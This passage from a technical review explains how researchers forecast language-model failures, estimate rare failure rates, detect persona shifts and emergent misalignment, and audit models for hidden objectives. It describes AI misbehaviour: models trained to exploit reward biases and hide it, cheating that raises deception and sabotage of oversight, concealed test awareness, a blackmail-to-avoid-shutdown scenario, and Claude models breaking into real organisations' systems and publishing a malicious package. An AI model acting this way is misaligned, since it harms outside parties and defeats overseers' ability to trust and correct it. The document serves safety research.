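The supplement also shows that the result can depend on where researchers divide shallow layers from deep ones. One version of the measure explained 75% of the variation with the best dividing line and less than 50% with every other line they tried. Finding the best line required the models' accuracy on new data, which a forecaster doesn't have. Extracting a circuit also took about 13 times as long as running the model on the same pictures.

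### When there is only one model

All these predictions compare a model with others like it. The Harvard team needed many bracket models to learn how often those with a hierarchical head follow the nesting rule, and Juneja and colleagues needed many copies of BERT to find any groups. A company preparing to release a large language model usually has one final version and can't train a hundred more to find out what an attention pattern usually indicates.

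Peng and colleagues' measure for use after deployment avoids this by following a single model. It compares the circuit the model uses on familiar images with the one it uses on new images, and a larger change suggests a larger loss of accuracy. Its correlation with the model's performance was on average 34.1% better than that of existing measures. It needs no labels, but because it needs the new images, it can only detect a decline that has begun, not forecast one from familiar data. It also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. The researchers set this using artificially distorted images, and real shifts may alter circuits differently.

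Smaller models or different fine-tuned versions of the same model could serve as a comparison group if the sign means the same thing in all of them. RoBERTa shows that this can't be assumed even for closely related models. The Harvard team also expects individual attention heads to matter less in larger models, and points out that interpretable structure is harder to find when researchers don't already know which rules a model might have learned. Even in the bracket experiments, where the team had designed the data around two rules, 18 models followed a third.

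## Finding inputs that will fail and estimating how rare they are

The Harvard team designed its test strings so that the two rules it had in mind would give different answers. But developers preparing a release usually don't know which inputs would expose a fault in their model. If they know how the model carries out a task, they can work out which features of an input would make that mechanism fail, and write inputs with those features. They also need to know how often the failure will occur after release.

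### From a mechanism to a failing input

Researchers first describe what a component of the model responds to and how it affects the output. They then write an input containing something that should activate the component even though the correct answer doesn't call for the component's effect. Finally, they run the model on that input and on controls, which are inputs with other changes of a similar size. Without controls, a failure may show only that any unusual change makes the model fail.

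Researchers first used interpretability to find inputs that would fail in image classifiers. In 2019, Carter and colleagues published *Activation Atlas*, a map of the features inside a network that recognises everyday objects and animals. One feature that counted towards "great white shark" looked like a baseball, perhaps because red stitching on white resembles a shark's open mouth. When the researchers pasted a baseball into a picture of a grey whale, the network classified the picture as a great white shark.

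In 2020, Mu and Andreas described neurons by logical combinations of concepts and used the descriptions to edit inputs. One of their models judged whether one sentence entails another. It had a neuron that responded to "nobody" in the second sentence and made the answer "contradiction" more likely, so a harmless phrase such as "nobody but" could produce a wrong answer. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found that some neurons in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with over 99% confidence.

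Random testing would have been very unlikely to produce a whale with a baseball. But a striking example doesn't show how many other attempts failed. Forecasts of this kind can also be wrong, as one would have been for GPT-2's circuit for names.

Lee and colleagues propose writing test sentences about professions and gender, but they also point out that a feature that tracks gender in most text may stop doing so in sentences about someone's job. Researchers then couldn't use it to study how gender and profession interact. They also have to choose a measure of entanglement before the test, such as the angle between two sets of directions or the distance between two groups of activations, because different measures can lead to different predictions of failure.

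### A visual illusion for a language model

In the more recent *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and court rulings. To predict a break, a model has to compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word, although it receives tokens rather than characters.

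Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters have passed since the last line break. Roughly, they multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correct for long and short tokens. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines, and later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the expected next word. The researchers could change whether Claude predicted a line break by replacing the activations for one count with the average activations for another.

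The count is correct only if it starts in the right place, so the heads involved attend to the previous line break. Gurnee and colleagues searched a wider range of text for cases where these heads attend to something else. They found that in git diffs, which record changes to code, the heads attend to the marker "@@", after which it makes sense to restart the count. The researchers reasoned that "@@" in ordinary prose might mislead the heads.

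The researchers tested this on a passage about aluminium, at a point where the next word would not fit on the line. Claude originally gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Inserting "@@" without changing the line's length disrupted that prediction, and the heads attended to "@@" as well as to the line break. Inserting "@@" also misled Claude when the researchers asked it directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text, regardless of the order of the answer options.

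As controls, they inserted 180 different two-character sequences at the same positions. Most moderately lowered the probability of a line break, which usually remained the most likely prediction. A few disrupted the prediction substantially. Most of these were code-related sequences or delimiters, and many also drew the heads' attention away. The controls therefore support the explanation, but they also revealed triggers that nobody had predicted.

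*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* cites the illusion as a case where researchers used attention patterns to predict a specific failure, and so confirmed a causal account. It is one of the clearest examples of predicting a failure from a mechanism. But the controls all used one passage, so they show which sequences disrupt the model's prediction there, not how often "@@" would do so in other texts.

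A description of a mechanism also holds only for a limited range of inputs. The activations for different character counts lie along a curve that resembles a helix, and *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) measures how closely a model follows it. For counts of 20 to 150 characters, the helix accounted for 69% of the variation. When the researchers extended the range to 300, it accounted for only 18%. A forecaster therefore can't use the helix to work out what the model will do on long lines, although the model may still count correctly.

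Forcing the model to fit the description better didn't solve the problem. Training it towards an idealised helix raised the fit to 93% in the usual range, but the fit reached only 34% in the extended one. The resulting model also misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 for a version trained on the task.

### What clean tests leave open

Few people type "@@" in the middle of ordinary prose, so this illusion will rarely affect users. Other triggers may be more common, or cause serious harm when they occur. The usual way to estimate how often a model fails is to run it on a sample of requests and count the failures.

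Suppose a model fails on a share $r$ of requests. The chance that $n$ independent test requests all succeed is $(1-r)^n$. The highest failure rate that remains plausible after $n$ clean tests, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-r)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. Over a billion requests, the number of failures could then be anywhere from zero to about 300,000. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion requests, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

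A model that fails once in a million requests would fail about 1,000 times in a billion, but 10,000 tests would find no failures 99% of the time. This calculation assumes that test requests resemble real ones, which is doubtful when some users are trying to break the model.

Sampling is hard to beat for failures that occur once in a few hundred requests, because it requires no theory of how the model works. A forecaster can make claims about much rarer failures without billions of tests only by adding an assumption or proving something about the model.

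### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

A test that finds no failures still contains information about how likely the model is to fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a test might comply with the same request once in a thousand attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces an unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it from the probabilities the model gives to a particular harmful answer, or by generating many answers to the same query. Neither method requires looking at the model's activations.

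Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, so the risk comes mainly from the worst ones. Let $\pi_n$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score and assume that, among the worst queries, the score rises in a straight line as the logarithm of $n$ grows:

$$\psi_n=-\ln(-\ln \pi_n),\qquad \ln\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi_n+b$$

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten worst test queries and extend the line.

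For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\ln\pi_n$ by two thirds. The forecast elicitation probability is about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failures.

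Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, which included smaller test sets, the share was 72%. Some misses were much larger, so the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

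Small risks also add up. If query $i$ has elicitation probability $\pi_i$, the chance of at least one failure among $n$ queries is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\pi_i)$$

If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous. When the team forecast this total risk from 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

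The method assumes that test queries come from the same source as later ones. The team tested it only on deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. A straight line fitted to the ten worst queries also can't reveal a cause of failure that affects none of them. For example, if a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, queries without the phrase may show no sign of the problem.

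### Searching for failures and extrapolating from activations

Methods that use the model's internals might find such a cause. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several of these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The model "failed", in an artificial sense, whenever its top choice for the next token was a particular token that it very rarely ranked first. The inputs were random sequences, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or shuffled English words.

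The researchers measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type, and selected tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would rarely have found even one case.

One approach, importance sampling, deliberately tests inputs that are likely to fail and then corrects for having chosen them. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability of input $x$, and $q(x)$ its probability in the deliberately skewed test, then

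$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x\text{ fails}]\right]$$

Suppose a model fails on 80% of inputs that contain a certain word and on no others, and one input in a million contains that word. If a researcher puts the word in half the test inputs, the model will fail on 40% of all the test inputs. The test made the word 500,000 times more common, so the researcher counts each failure as 1/500,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is therefore 0.4 divided by 500,000, or 8 in ten million, which matches the true rate of 80% of one in a million.

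Wu and Hilton found suitable inputs by using gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect the score of the target token. The method requires access to the weights, but not an explanation of how the model works.

Their other approach doesn't need to find a failing input. It records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would stray far enough to produce the target token. The best version splits each activation into a part $a$ along one important direction and a remainder $b$. If the two parts vary independently, any observed $a$ could occur with any observed $b$, so $n$ activations yield $n^2$ combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target:

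$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j): a_i+b_j \text{ produces the target}\}$$

With 65,536 activations, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect events with a probability of one in a billion. The method's weakness is that it assumes $a$ and $b$ are independent. If large values of $a$ never occur with large values of $b$, the method counts failures that can't happen.

Importance sampling did best, followed by the method of combinations, and both beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true rates, which a developer wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that without such an adjustment, importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no failing input. The method of combinations tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

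Parulekar and Liu propose a method that divides a rare event into more common steps. Let $s$ be the target token's lead over its strongest rival, which is negative while the token is behind. For a series of rising levels $L_1,\dots,L_K$, where $L_K=0$ and $L_0=-\infty$,

$$\Pr(s\ge 0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

The method splits an event with a probability of one in a million into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, it keeps the activations closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and raises the threshold. A distribution fitted to ordinary activations keeps the copies realistic.

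The best method depends on which errors matter most. The new method was the best or tied for the best on all three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the method of combinations did better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe might prefer that bias, though it doesn't rule out underestimates. A single estimate from any of these methods can be far off, since the errors for different tokens were scattered by between 0.6 and 3.1 powers of ten. Some of the activations that such methods consider may also not correspond to any possible text.

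All these results concern small models, random inputs and a single output token, whereas a harmful answer from a chatbot is much longer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to whole answers. Parulekar and Liu steer a model's activations to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight them by how likely the original model is to give them. In some versions, the unsafe model writes only the beginning and the original finishes the answer, so the samples stay closer to what the original would write. They report that the method needs far fewer samples than sampling from the original model directly.

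Such estimates could supply the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues need for their extrapolation. Their method can take a lot of compute when it has to generate hundreds of answers per query, and they suggest importance sampling as a remedy. Using activations reduces the compute needed to measure each query, but the forecast for a larger deployment still comes from extrapolation.

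Importance sampling fails when nobody can find inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the probability of that code is easy to calculate by treating the codes as random. Inputs that set off a well-hidden trigger in a model can be similarly hard to find, and the same problem arises in audits for hidden objectives.

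### Estimating behaviour from the weights alone

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, has since concentrated on estimates that don't require searching for failures. Its essay *Competing with sampling* describes a more specific goal, to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton presents the conjecture behind this goal, that a method that exploits the network's structure should be able to estimate anything at least as well as sampling can.

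The centre achieved this for a simple case in May 2026. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied networks without attention heads whose weights were random numbers. Instead of running inputs through such a network, they calculate how a whole distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer. If the activations have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, multiplying them by a weight matrix $W$ gives

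$$\mu\mapsto W\mu,\qquad \Sigma\mapsto W\Sigma W^{\top}$$

This step is exact, but the nonlinear steps between the multiplications require approximations. The method therefore also tracks some of the ways the activations depart from a bell curve.

For a network with $n$ neurons per layer and a small enough target error $\varepsilon$, the method's number of operations grows as $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. It did even better on rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with the computation needed for $N$ samples, the method sometimes came within 30% of the true probability of events 100 times rarer than $1/N$. For $N = 10{,}000$, those events have a probability of one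 in a million. Despite using fewer operations, the method often took longer to run than sampling because the team had not optimised it for real hardware.

The calculation is possible because these networks are untrained. Training can make particular combinations of many neurons important, and the method would have to identify which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center has made some progress with trained two-layer networks, but it is still very far from handling a language model. *AlgZoo*, the centre's collection of tiny models, includes one with only 432 parameters, and the centre would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on that model by analysing its mechanism.

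### Proving a bound

Estimates can be wrong without any warning, whereas a proof cannot. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues used their understanding of small transformers to prove that the models reach at least a certain accuracy. They write a checking program $C$ and prove that, for any weights $\theta$,

$$C(\theta)\le \text{accuracy}(\theta)$$

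Running $C$ on a trained model's weights then gives a guaranteed minimum for the model's success rate, and one minus that number is a guaranteed maximum for its failure rate.

The models had to find the largest of a few numbers. The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but quickly becomes impractical. Four numbers with 64 possible values each already make 16.8 million inputs. Understanding the mechanism shortens the proof. If an attention head always attends mostly to the largest number and later weights copy that number to the output, checking these two facts makes it unnecessary to run most combinations.

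Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave tighter bounds. The bound therefore tests the interpretation as well as the model, because an account that leaves out something important won't give a tight bound.

The difficulty comes from the part of the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. Suppose the explanation leaves ten small errors of 0.1 each. If their signs are random, they largely cancel and typically add up to about 0.3. A proof that doesn't check the signs has to allow for all ten having the same sign, which would total 1.0. Over many layers, such allowances can grow until the guaranteed accuracy is too low to be useful. The Alignment Research Center's methods use the typical value instead, so they are more precise but don't provide a guarantee.

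For rare failures, the bound would have to be extremely tight. A proof that a model is right at least 95% of the time allows up to 50 million failures in a billion requests. To improve on 10,000 tests without a failure, a proof would have to guarantee an accuracy above 99.97%. A proof also needs an exact definition of failure and of the inputs it covers, and nobody has such definitions for most of what users ask a chatbot.

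### Counting a known trigger

For large trained models, knowledge of a mechanism can still help to estimate a failure rate when it leads to a trigger that developers can count. If $T$ means that a request contains the trigger, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\ \ge\ \Pr(T)\,\Pr(\text{failure}\mid T)$$

Suppose researchers discover that a certain delimiter makes a model misread tables of medicine doses. Without running the model, they search the text of past requests and find the delimiter in two out of every million. They then run the model on 500 requests that contain the delimiter, and the model fails on 150. The overall failure rate is therefore at least about 6 in ten million. With random sampling, they would need more than a million tests to expect one such failure.

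If the same model has also passed 10,000 random tests, its true failure rate probably lies between 6 in ten million and 3 in 10,000. Over a billion requests, that is between 600 and 300,000 failures. Finding more triggers can raise the lower bound, but lowering the upper bound requires more random tests without a failure, a proof, or an assumption about the unexamined inputs.

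## Forecasting harmful traits and auditing models before release

Developers can count how often a known trigger occurs, but some failures come from a general trait, such as flattery or recklessness, that can show up on many kinds of input. Training can produce such traits unintentionally, so researchers try to forecast them from the training data, and auditors search finished models for traits that nobody forecast.

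### Predicting a change of character from training data

Suppose again that a company plans to train a model further on customer-service chats, and a researcher suspects that the new model will agree with users' mistakes more often. The researcher could check this with a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers only have to describe the trait in ordinary words, and the rest of the method can run automatically.

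The model answers questions under two kinds of instructions, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

Researchers find a model's refusal direction by the same kind of subtraction. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting a multiple weakens it. Researchers can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activations extend along $v$.

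To make a forecast, they apply this measurement to the training data before training starts. Let $h(x,y)$ be the average activation while the model processes answer $y$ to question $x$. For each question $x_i$, the training data contain an answer $y_i$, and the model in its current state would give an answer $y'_i$. The average difference along the persona vector is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big(h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,y'_i)\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

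If $\Delta$ is large and positive, the training answers show more of the trait than the model's own answers do, so training on them should strengthen it. Suppose the chats average 3.5 along the vector for agreeing with mistakes and the model's own answers average 2.0, so $\Delta$ is 1.5. If a second set of chats has a $\Delta$ of 0.1, the researcher would forecast that the first set will make the model more prone to agree with mistakes than the second will. The company could also read the highest-scoring chats and remove some of them before training.

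By itself, $\Delta$ only ranks datasets. To forecast how often the new model will agree with mistakes, researchers must first train other models and measure how $\Delta$ relates to the changes in their behaviour. That relationship may not hold for another training method. Like a probe, the vector can also pick up a feature that merely accompanies the trait. If the instructions to agree with mistakes also make the answers more cheerful, a set of cheerful but accurate chats will raise a false alarm. Researchers can also compute a vector only for a trait they have thought of.

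### Broad misalignment after narrow training

Some training data produce traits that nobody would think to check for. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training OpenAI's model GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

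The team trained versions of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or incorrect advice in one field, such as health or law. They then asked each version 44 questions and measured how often its answers showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Versions trained on correct code or advice did not become misaligned.

To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activation on the 44 questions before and after training, and kept the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most. Then they steered GPT-4o with each of these and selected the ten with the strongest control over misalignment. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", is active on the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and on jailbreaks in which a user asks a model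 to play a character. Several of the others concern sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model had learned to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. In their account, training on bad car advice strengthens a malicious character because imitating that character makes such advice more likely, and the character's other behaviour then becomes more likely too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and made misaligned models behave almost normally. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found stories about villains and domination.

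The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned versions of GPT-4o from the aligned ones. But the team had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features, so a classification threshold chosen on these models would still need testing on models trained in other ways.

The feature also responded to smaller amounts of bad data than the behavioural test did. When the team mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, the test detected misalignment at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was already substantially more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still 0%.

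This warning came at a lower proportion of bad data, but each proportion was a separate training run. The test found no misalignment in the model trained on 5% bad data, so a developer deciding whether to release that model could not know whether the feature was a false alarm or a sign of misbehaviour too rare for the test to catch. The warning is more clearly useful for deciding what data to train on, because more of the same data did produce misalignment.

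A model trained to cheat on coding tasks provides better evidence that the toxic persona feature can give early warning. The model scored 0% on the main test of 44 questions, but the feature was more active than before, and other tests showed that the model had become more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was easier than a real search for unknown traits. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, had questions that elicited it, and compared models before and after a short round of training. When they ranked features using only the training examples, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone reading the descriptions of those 100 features might have become suspicious, but would have needed behavioural tests to find out which features mattered.

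An early warning would have been useful here because the misalignment was easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to about 0.1%.

### Turning activations into sentences

A persona vector covers one named trait, and a sparse autoencoder is limited to the features in its dictionary. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built at Anthropic, can describe an activation in any words.

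It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, called the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short explanation $z$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation $\hat h$ close to the original. Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

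$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The verbalizer initially wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text by Claude Opus 4.5. That brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

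Even at 0.8, the explanation misses a fifth of the variation, and features with little variance can matter a great deal. The training also doesn't reward explanations for being true, so the two copies could have developed a private code in which ordinary words carry hidden information. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the words' ordinary meaning.

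Invented details in the explanations are a bigger problem. For a passage about Korean historical records, the explanations named a source that the passage did not mention. General themes were more often correct than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often correct than isolated ones. However, the researchers could check only claims about the text, because there is nowhere to look up whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true.

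The researchers tested whether an explanation captured something that influences the output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", the explanation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the references from rabbits to mice, converted the original and edited explanations back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. About half the time, the poem ended with a mouse instead.

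During the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool helped researchers find out why early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The explanations showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched, often before the message contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples in the training data.

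In another case, the auditors gave the model a calculator they had rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and a separate method that traces the influence of individual features gave the same result.

In both cases, the auditors had already seen the behaviour and used the tool to explain it. Finding the cause before release still helps, because a developer can correct the faulty training examples and predict that this will remove the problem. Searching for unknown problems is harder. The tool writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

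### Awareness of being tested

The explanations also helped the auditors estimate how often the model recognised a test, and so how far to trust the results. They sampled 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if the explanation of any of those tokens indicated that the model was being evaluated. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and below 1% on real conversations from claude.ai.

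Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 16 evaluations. On ten of them, the explanations indicated more than 5% of the time that the model was aware of being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never said it was being tested.

Real conversations and tests cover different subjects, which could partly explain these differences. To check this, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests while keeping the task the same. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had made. After rewriting, measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also steered the model towards and away from its internal representation of being tested, and measured awareness rose and fell accordingly.

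The measure is good for comparing tests but poor as an absolute figure. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the explanations showed awareness less often than the model's written reasoning did. The relevant passage was a small part of a long response, and the 50 randomly chosen tokens often fell outside it.

When a model recognises a test, auditors can investigate how it would have behaved otherwise by steering it away from representing the situation as a test and running the test again. If harmful actions become more common, the original result made the model look too safe. An easier alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, but it may work this out only when asked, and a deceptive model could lie.

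### Searching for a planted flaw

Nobody knows how many hidden flaws a real model has, so researchers test auditing methods on models in which they have planted one. In 2025, Marks and colleagues built such a model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which claimed that the programs used to score AI answers share 52 odd biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor succeeds by discovering that the model has learned about these supposed biases and exploits them.

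Earlier auditors succeeded mainly by tracing the behaviour back to the planted documents. Sparse autoencoders helped only if their training data contained those documents, much as an autoencoder trained on web text failed to learn a good refusal feature. In the new experiment, an AI auditor used a natural language autoencoder trained on ordinary text. Anthropic reports that the auditor found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the model's training data. Auditors without the natural language autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

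This is a clear gain from internal access, but most attempts still failed, and the researchers had an advantage a real auditor would lack, because they trained the autoencoder on a layer where earlier work had located a feature for these scoring errors. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed individual preferences but not the motive behind them. The tool also did little to help auditors find more of the odd behaviours. It mainly helped them connect behaviours they had already found, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, to a common cause.

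When auditors could search the planted documents, searching alone worked well and the new tool added nothing. They did worse when they could also search data from later stages of training. They tended to assume that the problem came from those stages and looked there first.

Testing a method on one planted flaw gives only limited evidence of how well it works. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They trained half the models on example conversations and the other half on documents describing the behaviour. They also trained every model not to admit to its behaviour. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and submitted ten guesses about what it was hiding. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right.

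With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found 35.5% of the behaviours. The table shows how this changed with some of the additional tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many text openings for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
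| A second model writes many beginnings of answers for the target to finish | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not access the model's internals. When the investigator had to write each prompt itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so their advantage comes from trying many varied prompts.

Internal access helped in only some cases. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with stronger training against confession, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the investigator less successful. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model.

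The investigator was part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate evidence in a separate test and still not help in an investigation. In some cases the investigator rarely used the tool, and in others it could not tell useful evidence from noise or work out what the evidence meant. A more capable investigator might therefore gain more from the same tools.

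The auditor's task also differs between the two experiments. Many of the behaviours in AuditBench, such as flattery, appear in ordinary answers if the investigator tries enough prompts, but the motive in the Haiku experiment doesn't appear in any single answer. Internal access seems to help most when auditors need to know why a model behaves as it does and can't search its training data.

Success rates on planted flaws also don't measure how often false alarms occur, because every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour and the investigator knows it has one. If few real models have a serious hidden flaw, false alarms could outnumber correct reports, as they can in forecasts of rare failures.

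### What internal analysis revealed before the 2026 incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve hidden information in a fictional setting. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

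Anthropic examined these incidents in detail and attributes them to two traits. One is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a task. The other is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

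The system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic's June 2026 report on testing the model, contains the closest thing to a warning from internal analysis. It says that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. The card also says that the model did not always mention that it was aware of being tested.

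So Anthropic had identified recklessness, and an internal sign that went with it, before it disclosed the incidents. But it did not say in the card in what situations the trait would cause serious harm, as a checkable forecast would have to. It gave a reassuring overall assessment, rating the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than Claude Mythos Preview's, but better than that of all other earlier Claude models.

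The internal finding could have supported a more specific forecast. Clearer evidence of harm should stop a model that acts recklessly because it doesn't recognise the harm, but may make little difference to one that recognises the harm and acts anyway. Anthropic's later experiments fit the second case fairly well. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that this might be so from about 11% to 88%. It went beyond its assigned targets in about 45% of runs with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that a system was real stopped it from publishing the package there.

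The same forecast would have been less useful for Claude Opus 4.7, which already described its target as a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. More evidence that the company was real changed the model's behaviour little. The model acted against the company in about 69% of runs, which fell to 23% with a notice that access was not permitted and to zero with an explicit prohibition.

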